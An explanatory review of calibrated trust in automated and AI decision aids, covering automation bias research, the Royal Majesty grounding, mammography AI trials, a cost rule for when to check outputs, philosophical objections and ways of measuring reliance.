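# Calibrated Trust in AI Systems: Showing Uncertainty, Revealing Failures and Training on Hard Cases

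## Operators, automated aids and the two ways of relying wrongly

In human factors, the study of how people work with machines, trust calibration means how well a person's trust in an automated system matches what that system can do. It matters wherever a person is responsible for a decision that a machine helps them make, as when a pilot uses an autopilot or a doctor uses software that reads scans. This person, whom researchers call the operator, can accept the system's output, check it or override it.

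In breast cancer screening, a radiologist examines a mammogram, an X-ray image of the breast, and decides whether to recall the woman for further tests. Traditionally, two radiologists read each examination. MASAI, a Swedish trial of 106,000 women, compared this practice with AI-supported reading. The AI gave each examination a risk score, which determined whether one or two radiologists read it, and marked suspicious findings on the images. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* gives the final results, published in *The Lancet* in 2026. AI-supported screening found 29% more cancers without raising false positives, and radiologists had 44% less reading to do. Doctors later diagnosed 82 cancers between screening rounds in the AI-supported group, compared with 93 in the other group.

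Those totals are for the radiologists and the AI together. On each image, the radiologist still has to decide how much weight to give a mark or the absence of one, because the AI marks some harmless tissue and leaves some cancers unmarked. A radiologist who always follows the AI repeats all of its errors, while one who always ignores it gets no benefit from it.

### Trust and reliance

In *Trust in automation*, a widely used review from 2004, Lee and See distinguish trust from reliance. They define trust as the attitude that an agent, human or machine, will help a person reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and the person has something to lose. Reliance is the behaviour of leaving a task to the system or accepting its output. A radiologist trusts an AI if she thinks well of it, and relies on it if she clears an image because the AI left it unmarked.

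Lee and See base their separation of trust from reliance on a chain taken from the psychologists Icek Ajzen and Martin Fishbein. Beliefs about a system shape an attitude towards it, the attitude shapes an intention, and the intention leads to an action if circumstances allow. Trust is the attitude, so other things can also affect what the operator does. An operator may trust an automatic controller and intend to use it, but have no time to engage it, or find that setting it up takes more effort than it saves.

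Operators' self-confidence also affects how much they rely on automation. They tend to choose manual control when they have little trust in the system and a lot of confidence in themselves, and automation when they have little confidence in themselves. In one experiment that Lee and See describe, a navigation aid's errors reduced drivers' trust in it and use of it more in a familiar city than in an unfamiliar one. In another, people had more confidence in their own ability than in automation that was based on their behaviour and performed exactly as well as they did.

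Workload can produce reliance almost by itself. People who monitor an automated system while doing other tasks miss many of its failures, whereas people with nothing else to do catch nearly all of them. The result held when researchers repeated the multitask experiments with highly experienced pilots and with infrequent faults.

Operators' actions also affect what they can learn about an automated aid. Someone who switches off an automatic pump controller can no longer see how it performs, so their distrust may outlast the fault that caused it. The problem is smaller with the marks software puts on a mammogram, because the radiologist can compare them with the image whether or not they act on them.

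### Misuse and disuse

The usual names for the two ways of relying wrongly, misuse and disuse, come from Parasuraman and Riley's 1997 review of how people use automation. Misuse is over-reliance, which can lead to poor monitoring and biased decisions. Disuse is the neglect or underuse of automation that would have helped. For a single piece of advice, over-reliance means accepting a wrong output, and under-reliance means rejecting a correct one. Parasuraman and Riley also used the term abuse for cases where designers and managers automate tasks without due regard for the effect on human performance. In their account, abuse can encourage both misuse and disuse.

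Lee and See's example of over-reliance is the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*. On June 10, 1995, on its way from Bermuda to Boston with 1,509 people on board, the ship ran aground on a shoal about 10 miles east of Nantucket Island. Nobody was hurt, but the damage and lost revenue came to about $7 million. The *Safety Recommendation* (1997) from the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) to the cruise line explains that the trouble began about 52 minutes after departure, when the cable connection to the ship's GPS antenna separated. The GPS receiver switched to dead reckoning, which estimates a position from heading and speed. The autopilot's software could not detect the switch, so the autopilot no longer corrected for wind, current and sea. When the ship grounded, it was about 17 miles from where its officers thought it was.

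The officers had several chances to notice. The chief officer saw a radar target where he expected the buoy at the entrance to the traffic lanes, and did not confirm it by eye. He later explained that the information on the central console had made a visual check seem unnecessary. The target was probably a different buoy that marked a shoal. The second officer, who took over the watch, never saw the next buoy but told the ship's master that he had. He took no action when lookouts then reported tower lights, a flashing red light, and blue and white water ahead. He also did not check a separate radio navigation system, which he knew was accurate in those waters.

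The NTSB's finding of probable cause included the watch officers' over-reliance on the automation, the company's failure to train them, deficiencies in the design of the bridge system and the second officer's inaction. The autopilot's manufacturer offered classroom and simulator courses, but the owner had bought none. The second officer had learned the system by reading manuals, watching colleagues and using it under supervision in routine conditions, and so had probably had very little practice in recognising a malfunction.

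Under-reliance leaves less of a record because it seldom causes accidents for investigators to examine. Lee and See cite Shoshana Zuboff's 1988 field study of workplaces that were adopting computers, in which some paper-mill operators rejected the automated controllers and so undermined their potential benefits. One operator whom Zuboff interviewed about computerised process control had once judged a boiler by its sound and the colour of its fire, and felt uncomfortable without those signs. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, describes a plant where managers had to be present during the night shift because otherwise the operators switched the process to manual. She connects such behaviour with the value people place on their skill, which makes them confident that they can take over if they must and gives them standing among their colleagues. Better evidence of the controller's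 reliability would not have addressed these concerns.

False alarms are a common cause of disuse, and Parasuraman and Riley trace many of them to designers who forget how rare real problems are. Suppose one case in a thousand is a real problem, and an alarm catches every real problem but also sounds for 5% of the harmless cases. In a thousand cases it will sound about 51 times, and about 50 of those alarms will be false. An operator who learns to ignore the alarm will be right about 50 times in 51, but will miss the real problem.

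### Errors of omission and commission

When an automated aid fails to warn of a problem and the operator misses it too, the operator has made an error of omission. Following the aid's wrong advice, either without checking it or despite evidence against it, is an error of commission. Both errors can come from automation bias, the tendency to favour an automated output over other evidence.

The psychologist Linda Skitka measured both kinds of error in a laboratory study for NASA, reported in *Automation*. In the study, 80 students did tasks modelled on flying. They kept a symbol on a moving target with a joystick, responded to gauges that strayed into a red zone, and pressed a button at points along a route. Half had an automated aid that announced events and recommended responses. Skitka told these students that the aid could miss events or give faulty information, but that the other instruments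 were always accurate. Out of 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave a wrong directive on another six.

Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, compared with 0.18 for students without it. The aided group also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong directives, although the instruments contradicted every one. Only one student followed none, and 23.1% followed all six.

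Yet the aided students did better overall, with 88.67 correct responses out of 100 against 83.68. They gained more on the 88 events that the aid handled properly than they lost on the other twelve, where they averaged fewer than six correct responses and the unaided students were almost always correct. The aid is worth having if those twelve events are routine, but if one of them is a fire, five more correct responses overall don't make up for the greater risk of responding wrongly to it.

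The students also underrated the aid, estimating on average that it announced about 81% of events when it announced 94%. They still followed it about two times in three when instruments they knew to be accurate showed that it was wrong. They needed to recognise when it was failing, and lowering their opinion of it further would not obviously have helped.

Experienced professionals also make these errors. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on a standard scale. The radiologists saw a suggested rating for each image, which they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish the system's credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Very experienced readers rated 82.3% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion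 was right and 45.5% when it was wrong, compared with 79.7% and 19.8% for inexperienced readers. Experience reduced the effect but did not remove it. The experimenters used no real AI and chose the rate of wrong suggestions themselves, so these figures cannot be used to estimate error rates in clinics.

A 2025 radiography study, *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, found a smaller loss. Participants gave a diagnosis, saw the AI's feedback and could then change their answer. Their accuracy rose by 13.4 percentage points where the AI was right and fell by 4.8 points where it was wrong (9.6 points among students). Because the study recorded each person's first answer, the fall measures correct answers that people gave up after seeing the AI's.

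### Complacency and its critics

Complacency means checking an automated system less often than its reliability warrants. Automation bias concerns how operators weigh what they see rather than how they monitor, though the two overlap in practice. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review of the experiments, attributes much of both to attention. Complacency appears when manual tasks compete with the automated one for the operator's attention. It affects experts as well as novices, and simple practice does not eliminate it. The review also concludes that training and instructions do not prevent automation bias, which anyone proposing training as the solution has to address.

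The word "complacency" has critics because it blames the operator. Alberdi, Strigini and colleagues (2009), in *Why are people's decisions sometimes worse with computer support?*, studied an earlier generation of software that marked suspicious areas on mammograms. The software reduced errors for some readers on some cases and increased them for other readers and cases. Complacency could not explain the harm, which sometimes occurred among readers who said they mistrusted the tool.

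Alberdi and colleagues suggest several other ways a reader could miss a cancer. Making the software more sensitive usually makes it produce more false marks as well. Readers spend time and effort ruling out each one, and may then fail to finish searching the image. A reader may also become less cautious about a borderline feature, putting off the decision to recall a patient until the software's marks appear. In the first case the reader is not relying on the software at all, and telling the reader to trust it less would not reduce the number of false marks.

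Lee and See cite the argument that an operator with many duties is right to check a reliable system only occasionally, weighing the effort of checking against the chance of a failure. Such an operator will miss some failures, so a missed failure does not prove complacency unless one also knows how reliable the system was and what else the operator had to do.

### From Bainbridge to Lee and See

Much of this was apparent before research on trust began. Bainbridge's 1983 paper, which deals mainly with industrial plants, begins by observing that designers automate what they can and leave the operator an arbitrary collection of other tasks. One of these is monitoring the automation. But people cannot effectively watch a display where very little happens for more than about half an hour. They also cannot check a computer's decisions in real time when it decides faster than they do and takes more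 into account. Bainbridge warned that unused skills decay. She concluded that operators need alarms to direct their attention, that automatic systems "should fail obviously", and that the most successful systems, which rarely need a human, may require the most spending on operator training.

Bainbridge explained why operators struggle to supervise automation. In 1987, Bonnie Muir asked what makes them rely on it, and applied to machines a psychological account of trust in close personal relationships. She expected trust to begin with a machine's predictability, move on to its dependability and end in faith. In later experiments, she and Neville Moray found that faith could come first, when operators had a written description of what the machine was for but had not yet seen it work. Muir's more durable contribution was the idea of calibration, that trust should match what the machine can do,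 so an operator can err by trusting it too much or too little.

Lee and See brought this work together in 2004. They added that trust should change enough when a system's capability changes (resolution) and apply to the right function at the right time (specificity). They proposed that interfaces and training should show operators what a system is for, how it works and how well it has performed, in a form they can understand.

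Three practices serve that aim in current AI systems. Designers can have a system state its uncertainty, for example by attaching to each output a confidence score, which estimates how likely the output is to be correct. They can reveal its failure patterns by documenting the conditions in which it goes wrong and warning operators when those conditions arise. Organisations that use these systems can train operators on realistic failures, so that operators practise recognising malfunctions before they face one in real use.

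## What it means for trust to match reliability

Lee and See describe how well an operator's trust matches a system's reliability in terms of calibration, resolution and specificity.

### Calibration, resolution and specificity

Lee and See define calibration as "the correspondence between a person's trust in the automation and the automation's capabilities". They call trust that exceeds the system's capabilities overtrust, which may lead to misuse, and trust that falls short of them distrust, which may lead to disuse. Their diagram plots the system's capability on the horizontal axis and the person's trust on the vertical axis. Trust matches capability along the diagonal, with overtrust above it and distrust below.

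The diagram assumes that trust and capability share a scale, which is hard to achieve in practice. In *Quantifying Calibration*, Goroza, McCarthy-Bui and colleagues (2025) planned a sorting game to test whether researchers can use a shared scale to measure how well the two match. Calibration also has a separate meaning, as a property of the machine's confidence scores. In this sense, outputs that the machine scores at 80% should be right about 80% of the time.

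Resolution is "how precisely a judgment of trust differentiates levels of automation capability". With good resolution, trust varies as much as capability does, so resolution is poor when large differences in capability produce only small differences in trust. For example, someone who trusts every system at about 70% is well calibrated for one that is right 70% of the time, but will misjudge most others. In several studies that Lee and See review, trust changed substantially with the automation's capability for some people and relatively little for others.

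Specificity is the degree to which trust attaches to a particular part or aspect of the system. A person's trust has high functional specificity if it reflects what individual functions and modes can do, and low functional specificity if it reflects the system as a whole. It has high temporal specificity if it follows moment-to-moment changes in capability, including those caused by a change in the situation, and low temporal specificity if it reflects only long-term changes.

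The grounding of the *Royal Majesty* involved both kinds of specificity. With functional specificity, the crew would have trusted the ship's autopilot less when it steered by dead reckoning than when it steered by GPS. With temporal specificity, they would have lowered that trust when the GPS receiver changed modes. People can make such distinctions. In experiments with several automatic controllers, a fault in one did not reduce operators' trust in similar controllers that worked independently of it.

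### What trust rests on

Lee and See group the information that supports trust under three headings. Performance is what the automation does, including its past record. Process is how it works and whether its methods suit the situation. Purpose is why its designers built it and whether the operator is using it as intended. For example, a radiologist might know how many cancers a program found in trials, roughly how it scores an image, and that its designers meant it for routine screening.

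Each kind of information helps a person make inferences about the others. A radiologist who knows that the program is for routine screening has reason to doubt that its trial results apply to a patient who has already had surgery. Trust based on several kinds of information also tends to be more stable than trust based on only one. Understanding a fault can help preserve trust. Small faults with unpredictable results reduced operators' trust more than large, constant faults did, and people kept relying on faulty automation when they knew about the fault in advance.

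Lee and See's first piece of design advice is "Design for appropriate trust not greater trust". The warning is necessary because designers can raise trust without improving the system. In the studies they review, a formal photograph of the author made a research article seem more trustworthy, and cool colours and a balanced layout made people trust a website more. More realistic images led people to trust and rely more on an aid for finding targets. Lee and See suggest that designing for appropriate trust may sometimes mean choosing a simpler system over a more capable one that operators can't understand.

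Making operators generally suspicious is not a safe alternative. In one experiment, people who scored high on a scale of complacency towards automation detected 53.4% of its failures, while people who scored low detected 18.7%. Lee and See suggest that trusting people may be better at adjusting their trust to what the automation can do, but say this needs more research.

### A calibrated average

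An aid that advises on 1,000 cases might be right in 98% of the 900 ordinary ones and 60% of the 100 unusual ones. It would then make 18 errors in the ordinary cases and 40 in the unusual ones, and be right in 94.2% of cases overall.

A decision aid might, for example, be right in 98% of ordinary cases and 60% of unusual ones, for an overall accuracy of about 94%. An operator who trusts it at 94% in every case is calibrated on average. Her trust is about 4 percentage points too low in ordinary cases, which makes little difference, but 34 points too high in unusual cases, which are a tenth of the total and contain more than two-thirds of the errors. Her trust has no resolution, meaning that it does not change when the aid's reliability does. Showing her the aid's overall accuracy would not correct this, because it would confirm what she already believes.

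Jacovi, Marasović and colleagues (2021) make the point with a more extreme case in *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence*. Suppose a model does no better than a coin toss on a yes-or-no question, but an explanation reveals that it does better on some kinds of case than on others. A user now has grounds to trust it on particular cases, even though its accuracy has not changed. Jacovi and colleagues conclude that trusting a model to be correct means being able to tell its correct cases from its incorrect ones, and does not depend on its general performance.

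### When to check an output

Knowing how reliable an output is does not settle whether to check it. Let p be the chance that the output is right, L the loss from acting on a wrong one, c the cost of a check and d the chance that a check catches an error. Accepting the output unchecked has an expected cost of (1 − p) × L. Checking it costs c, plus the expected loss from errors that the check misses, which is (1 − p) × (1 − d) × L. Checking is therefore cheaper when

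(1 − p) × d × L > c

The left side is the loss a check prevents on average. The rule assumes that correcting an error adds no further loss once the operator has caught it, and that checking never makes her reject a correct output.

Suppose that a check costs 1, an error costs 50 and a check catches 80% of errors. In an ordinary case, where the chance of error is 2%, a check prevents an average loss of 0.02 × 0.8 × 50 = 0.8, which is less than it costs. In an unusual case, where the chance of error is 40%, it prevents an average loss of 0.4 × 0.8 × 50 = 16. The operator should therefore check only the unusual cases.

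Her total cost is lowest when she checks only the unusual cases. If she never checks, the 58 errors cost 2,900. If she always checks, the checks cost 1,000 and the errors they miss cost 580, for a total of 1,580. If she checks only the unusual cases, the checks cost 100, the 18 errors in ordinary cases cost 900 and the errors her checks miss cost 400, for a total of 1,400.

Changing the loss from an error changes the best policy, even though the aid is exactly as reliable as before:

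| Loss from one error | Never check | Check everything | Check only unusual cases | Cheapest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 116 | 1,023 | 152 | Never check |
| 10 | 580 | 1,116 | 360 | Only unusual cases |
| 50 | 2,900 | 1,580 | 1,400 | Only unusual cases |
| 100 | 5,800 | 2,160 | 2,700 | Check everything |

An operator who assumes that every output is 94.2% likely to be correct has no reason to check only the unusual cases. If a check costs 1, she will think checking is worthwhile only when an error costs more than about 22. When an error costs 10, she checks nothing and the total cost is 580, although checking just the unusual cases would have reduced it to 360. When an error costs 50, she checks everything, and the checks on the 900 ordinary cases cost 900 but prevent only 720 in losses.

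Human factors researchers have long used this kind of reasoning. *Human versus automation in responding to failures* offers a criterion for deciding whether a person or a machine should detect failures, based on each one's rates of misses and false alarms, how good or bad each possible outcome would be, and how often failures occur.

In real decisions, the operator can often reject an output outright as well as accept or check it. The best policy then has two thresholds, according to *When to Trust the Cheap Check* (2026). She should reject outputs that are very likely to be wrong, accept those that are very likely to be right and thoroughly check those in between. Higher stakes do not always justify more checking. *When Is a Memory Safe Enough to Act On?* (2026) shows that demand for checks can rise with the stakes and then collapse, because it becomes better not to act. When the number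 of checks is fixed, *Selective Verification in Multi-Agent Orchestration with Large Language Models* (2026) finds that they should go first to the cases where a check reduces error most. If the operator in the example has time for only 50 checks, she should use them all on unusual cases.

### Calibrated trust and wrong decisions

An operator can judge an aid's reliability perfectly and still make the wrong decision about using it, for example because she and her employer may have different stakes. *Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) models a worker who chooses whether to hand a task to an AI and how much effort to put into verifying the result. As in the rule above, the benefit of verifying depends on the chance of an error, the chance of detecting it and the value of correcting it. The model also includes the effort of redoing the task and the chance that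 the worker gets it wrong too.

In their model, a worker with no biases or false beliefs may still delegate more than the organisation would like. Suppose an error in the example costs the organisation 50 but the operator only 2. Checking an unusual case then saves her 0.4 × 0.8 × 2 = 0.64, less than the effort it takes. She checks nothing, and the organisation bears the full 2,900. Better information about the aid would not change her decision, but a larger personal stake or an easier check might.

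Huang and colleagues also find that very small differences in workers' ability to detect errors can lead them to behave very differently, because a worker switches from one way of working to another at a threshold. In the example, where an error costs 50, checking an unusual case is worthwhile only if the check catches more than 5% of errors. An operator who cannot recognise the aid's errors gains nothing from checking, however suspicious she is.

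Wisniewski, Ting and Matzen (2024), in *Trust Us*, raise a related objection to Lee and See's definition of appropriate trust. In their example, a driver judges a navigation system accurately but underrates her own ability to find the way, so she may follow a detour when she should have stayed on her usual route. They call trust appropriate when a person decides to use the system in the situations where she should, given the likely results of using it or not.

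Lee and See allow for the driver's mistake, but they treat self-confidence as a separate influence on reliance. Their definition is useful for assessing whether a person understands the machine, and Wisniewski and colleagues' definition is useful for assessing whether she made the right choice.

### Trust at the right level for the wrong reason

Someone might trust an AI system at the right level because its interface looks professional. Jacovi and colleagues call such trust unwarranted because, in their definition, warranted trust must result from the system's trustworthiness, meaning its ability to do what the person trusts it to do. The test is whether changing that ability would change the person's trust. A well-funded developer may produce both a good model and a good interface, so the two often occur together. But if the model got worse and the interface stayed the same, trust based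 on the interface would not fall.

Philosophers similarly distinguish well-grounded trust, which is at the right level, from justified trust, which rests on good evidence. As *On the Need to Rethink Trust in AI Assistants for Software Development* (2025) explains, trust can have either quality without the other. A person who trusts a system the right amount by chance has well-grounded but unjustified trust.

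Jacovi and colleagues note that researchers sometimes use "calibrated" to mean "warranted", but trust can be one without being the other. Trust that rises and falls with a system's reliability but is always 20 points too high is warranted, because reliability causes it, yet it is still overtrust. Trust that comes from an attractive interface may be at the right level today, but it will stay there after a software update doubles the error rate. Measuring resolution, or how closely trust follows changes in reliability, helps to expose this second problem. Observing an operator with one version of a system at one level of reliability cannot reveal it.

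### Unknown reliability

When nobody knows how reliable a system is, an operator in practice bases her trust on a test of it. Jacovi and colleagues describe trust based on a system's observed behaviour as essentially trust in the evaluation. Such an evaluation is informative only if the test cases represent those the system will meet, since a high score on ordinary cases is weak evidence of how it will handle unusual ones. Conditions must also not change much after the test, and the measure of success must capture what the user needs.

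Estimates for rare conditions are also imprecise. *Human-AI-Powered Hypothesis Testing* (2026) works out how to combine AI and human judgements when the AI's accuracy is known, but notes that people usually have to estimate that accuracy from cases they have verified themselves, for instance in a pilot. A pilot of 200 cases with the aid in the example would include about 20 unusual ones. If the aid got 12 of them right, its true reliability in such cases could plausibly be anywhere from about 40% to 80%.

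A range as wide as 40% to 80% may still be enough to act on. If an error costs 50, checking is worthwhile whenever reliability is below 97.5%, and the whole range is below that. The ordinary cases are harder to settle, because 882 correct outputs out of 900 are compatible with a true reliability of 97% or 99%, which are on opposite sides of the threshold. But a wrong choice this close to the threshold matters little, because a check there costs about as much as it saves. The operator needs to know which side of the threshold each kind of case is on, and a rough estimate can often tell her.

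When a system is new and has not been piloted, each check that reveals whether it was right also helps the operator decide which later outputs to check, a benefit the rule leaves out.

### Reliability that changes by the hour

Trust takes time to adjust after a fault. Lee and See report that a fault affects trust most at first and less over time, a pattern that a first-order differential equation can describe. The equation's time constant expresses how quickly trust adjusts. A model of this kind accounted for 60% to 86% of the variance in operators' patterns of reliance.

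Suppose an operator's trust lags behind a system's actual reliability, closing half the gap every hour. Reliability falls from 98% to 60% at noon and recovers at 2 p.m. Her trust is 79% at 1 p.m., about 70% at 2 p.m., and still only 91% at 4 p.m. Her average trust for the day could look reasonable, even though it was too high during the fault and too low after it.

Reacting faster to errors would only partly solve this, because an operator who lost trust after every error by a system that is right 98% of the time would often be responding to chance. A sign that conditions have changed is more useful, because she can adjust before any errors appear. On the *Royal Majesty*, the change in the GPS receiver's mode was such a sign, while the correct positions it reported before the antenna cable separated did not show whether later ones would be correct.

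If no one can detect the change, even an ideal operator can only base her trust on the system's average reliability across the conditions she cannot tell apart. In the 1,000-case example, trusting the aid at 94% on every case is a mistake only if she could have recognised the unusual ones. Whether trust can match reliability therefore depends on the available information as well as the operator.

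### The objection that machines cannot be trusted

Some philosophers argue that people can rely on machines but cannot trust them. *Honesty and Its Limits* (2026) recalls the philosopher Annette Baier's example of Immanuel Kant, whose habits were so regular that his neighbours used him as a clock. If he had slept in one day, they might have been disappointed, but he would not have betrayed their trust. In Baier's account, trust means relying on someone's good will towards you. As *Limits of trust in medical AI* (2025) explains, confidence that someone or something is reliable is therefore not enough for trust.

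*In AI We Trust* (Ryan, 2020) develops the objection by comparing three accounts of trust. In the rational account, trust is a prediction that someone will do what you expect. In the affective account, you also expect them to act out of good will towards you. The normative account replaces good will with an expectation about what they ought to do, so they must be able to bear responsibility if they fail. Ryan argues that AI has neither feelings nor moral responsibility, so it satisfies only the rational account.

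Ryan then argues that the rational account describes reliance rather than trust. His example is a sexist employer who treats the women on his staff well only because he fears legal sanctions. The women can rely on him to behave, but it would be odd to call him trustworthy. Similarly, people who use a lift every day may feel disappointed when it breaks, but not betrayed.

Ryan's practical concern is that calling AI trustworthy diverts responsibility from the people who develop and use it. *Beyond Abstract Compliance* (2026) raises the same concern and proposes speaking of trust in relationships that AI mediates.

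Defenders of the word "trust" reply that people already use it more broadly. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) adopts this broader sense, partly because people often use "trust" to mean reliance on an AI's capability. The philosopher Mark Coeckelbergh has suggested that people can have "quasi-trust" in machines that appear to them as social partners. Ryan answers that this trust is misplaced and may deceive people about what AI can do. *Data over dialogue* (2025) examines several defences of trust in medical AI and argues that none of them distinguishes trust from mere reliance or shows that it is more than trust in the developers.

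For calibration, much of this dispute is about which word to use. Lee and See acknowledge that automation has no intentions of its own, although it embodies those of its designers. They define trust as an attitude about whether the system will help, which does not require good will from the machine. If they had called this attitude "expected reliability", the 98% and 60% in the example would not change, and neither would the checking rule.

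Replacing "trust" with "reliance" would leave human factors researchers without a word for the operator's attitude, because they already use "reliance" for her behaviour.

The objection has more force when reliability is not the only thing that matters. *AI, Trust, and Teaming* (2026) describes research by Bertram Malle and Daniel Ullman that distinguishes performance trust, which is trust in something's reliability and capability, from moral trust, which is trust in its sincerity and ethics. People tend to be more concerned with performance when dealing with machines. But an AI that selects targets for weapons may hit them reliably and still lack safeguards against unlawful attacks. A system with such safeguards may hit fewer targets because it does not attack when the laws of war forbid it. A commander with perfectly calibrated trust in each system's ability to hit targets would still not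 know which one to use.

### Decisions without a known right answer

Benk and Sokol (2026) raise a newer objection in *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment*. They accept that people can trust AI but question whether trust should be the main concern. They imagine a hiker at a fork in a trail as a storm approaches. An AI tool correctly identifies the left path as shorter. The hiker takes it, finds no trees for shelter, slips on the wet ground and injures her head. Her trust in the tool's answer was justified, but that does not show whether she made a good decision.

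Benk and Sokol distinguish small-world problems, in which the options and possible outcomes are known, from large-world problems, in which some of them are unknown or unknowable. They argue that calibrated trust suits only small-world problems. It requires someone to know which outputs are correct, but many real decisions have no known correct answer. It also requires a stable standard, but an AI may change its user's goals and preferences as they work together. Finally, it assumes that the question is already settled, though deciding what to ask may be the hard part.

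Benk and Sokol add that accepting advice is only one way of dealing with uncertainty. The hiker could also wait for the fog to clear, turn back or ask someone more experienced. Researchers who ask only whether she should trust the tool overlook these possibilities. Benk and Sokol would rather have people and AI work out the goals, options and remaining uncertainties together, which is what they mean by alignment in both directions.

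One reply is that calibrated trust should be defined more precisely rather than replaced. Ziyang Guo and colleagues define reliance using statistical decision theory and compare people's decisions with the best possible ones. Benk and Sokol respond that this method works only once someone has specified the options and the value of each outcome. The checking rule has the same limitation, because an operator who cannot say how bad an error would be cannot assign a value to L.

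Another reply is that specificity already explains part of what went wrong on the trail. A hiker with high functional specificity would trust the tool to compare distances but would not treat its answer as advice about safety. This helps only if she is already thinking about safety, because more accurate trust in the tool will not remind her that she may need shelter. A tool that asked about her priorities might.

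Benk and Sokol still consider trust relevant, and they accept that calibration is useful for well-defined problems. Deciding whether a mark on a mammogram is cancer is close to such a problem, since a biopsy or later examinations will usually provide an answer. The problem is less well defined when a patient must choose between a treatment that may extend her life and one with fewer side effects. Even if she trusts an AI's survival estimates exactly as much as they deserve, she still has to decide how much the extra time is worth to her.

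## How the match between trust and reliability is measured

When researchers know the right answer to each case, they can compare an operator's trust with the system's accuracy. To measure trust, they may give her a questionnaire, ask how often she thinks the system is right, or record what she does with its outputs. A new design may appear to help under one method but not another.

### Questionnaires

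In a typical questionnaire, people rate how far they agree with statements about a system. *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues, 2023) used four statements, including "In my opinion, the AI is trustworthy", and participants rated each on a seven-point scale. Questionnaires are cheap and measure the attitude itself rather than its effects. But a rating of 5 out of 7 does not correspond to a particular level of accuracy, so it cannot show whether someone trusts the system too much.

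Ratings also predict behaviour only loosely. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people who reported more reliance on an AI system did follow its advice more often (r = 0.425), but their answers explained only about 18% of the variation in how often they did so. Schemmer and colleagues found that average trust was almost the same with the words behind an AI's advice highlighted (4.40) as without highlighting (4.45). Yet participants who saw the highlighting were more likely to change a wrong answer when the AI was right, which the researchers could not have learned from the questionnaire alone.

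### Estimates of accuracy

Asking an operator how often a system is right puts her trust and its reliability on the same scale. The simplest measure is the difference between them:

calibration gap = estimated accuracy − actual accuracy

A positive gap indicates overtrust. The students in Skitka's flying task had a gap of −13 percentage points.

Measuring resolution requires estimates at two or more levels of reliability:

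resolution = change in estimated accuracy ÷ change in actual accuracy

The earlier aid is right in 98% of ordinary cases and 60% of unusual ones, a difference of 38 points. If an operator estimates 95% and 76%, a difference of 19 points, her resolution is 19 ÷ 38 = 0.5, so her trust changes half as much as it should.

This method requires researchers to know the system's accuracy in each condition, which is easy in a laboratory, where they set it themselves, and much harder in a hospital. It also doesn't show whether operators act on their estimates of that accuracy. The students in Skitka's study underestimated their aid's accuracy but still often followed its wrong directives.

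### Acceptance, switching and checking

The most basic behavioural measures are the rates at which an operator accepts right and wrong outputs:

acceptance of right outputs = right outputs accepted ÷ all right outputs

over-reliance = wrong outputs accepted ÷ all wrong outputs

Under-reliance is the share of correct outputs that an operator rejects. Researchers need to measure it alongside over-reliance, because an operator can eliminate over-reliance by rejecting every output.

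Acceptance does not prove that the system influenced anyone. A doctor who has already reached a diagnosis will accept the same diagnosis from an AI. Schemmer and colleagues therefore had participants answer, see the AI's advice and then answer again. Their two measures count only cases in which the first answer and the advice differed:

relative AI reliance (RAIR) = wrong first answers changed to follow right advice ÷ all wrong first answers followed by right advice

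relative self-reliance (RSR) = right first answers kept despite wrong advice ÷ all right first answers followed by wrong advice

A person who always responded correctly to the advice would score 100% on both.

In the experiment, 199 people judged whether 16 hotel reviews were genuine or fake. The AI was normally 86% accurate, but the researchers chose reviews so that half its advice was wrong. Without highlighting, RAIR was 29.6% and RSR was 71.9%. With highlighting, RAIR rose to 38.9%, a borderline significant difference, while RSR did not change significantly.

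Participants in the first group switched to right advice 29.6% of the time and to wrong advice 28.1% of the time, which gives an RSR of 71.9%. Schemmer and colleagues interpret this high RSR as a sign that people could recognise wrong advice, but the similar rates suggest that it was high because participants mostly kept their first answers, whether the AI was right or wrong. With highlighting, participants switched to right advice about 39% of the time and to wrong advice about 31% of the time, which is weak evidence that they had become better at telling the two apart.

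One measure sometimes improves while the other gets worse. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), explanations that included examples produced a higher RAIR than explanations based only on features of the case. But they also produced a lower RSR than no explanation, meaning people more often followed the AI when it was wrong.

Asking people for a first answer has a drawback, because they may become attached to it. Schemmer and colleagues suggest this attachment could explain the low RAIR in their study. People who see the AI's advice straight away may rely on it more.

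Researchers can also measure how much an operator checks. *Measuring and Understanding Trust Calibrations for Automated Systems* (Wischnewski, Krämer and Müller, 2023) describes an experiment in which people looked for dangerous vehicles in images. They could inspect each image themselves or leave it to an automated aid, and they earned credit for speed and accuracy. The experimenters used the aid's reliability to work out how many images people should delegate. They counted delegating more than that as overtrust and delegating fewer as undertrust. But someone who judges the aid's reliability correctly may still delegate too many images to avoid work.

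### Wariness and discernment

An operator who starts rejecting more wrong outputs may have learned to recognise them, or may simply be rejecting more of everything. Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study how people make decisions from uncertain evidence, can separate these explanations. It assumes that each output gives the operator some impression of how likely it is to be right, and that she accepts it if that impression is strong enough. Sensitivity, written d′ and pronounced "d-prime", is the distance between her average impressions of right and wrong outputs, in units of their spread. The criterion, c, is how strong an impression she requires, measured from the midpoint between those averages. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026) gives the standard formulas:

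d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ × [z(H) + z(F)]

Here H is the share of right outputs she accepts, F is the share of wrong outputs she accepts, and z converts a proportion into the corresponding point on a standard normal curve. If d′ is zero, she cannot tell right outputs from wrong ones. A higher c means she is more reluctant to accept any output.

Suppose an AI is right in 80 of 100 cases, and an operator uses it with two different interfaces:

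| | Design A | Design B |
|---|---|---|
| Right outputs accepted | 78 of 80 (97.5%) | 62 of 80 (77.5%) |
| Wrong outputs accepted | 16 of 20 (80%) | 10 of 20 (50%) |
| Sensitivity (d′) | 1.96 − 0.84 = 1.12 | 0.76 − 0 = 0.76 |
| Criterion (c) | −1.40 | −0.38 |
| Outputs handled correctly | 82 | 72 |

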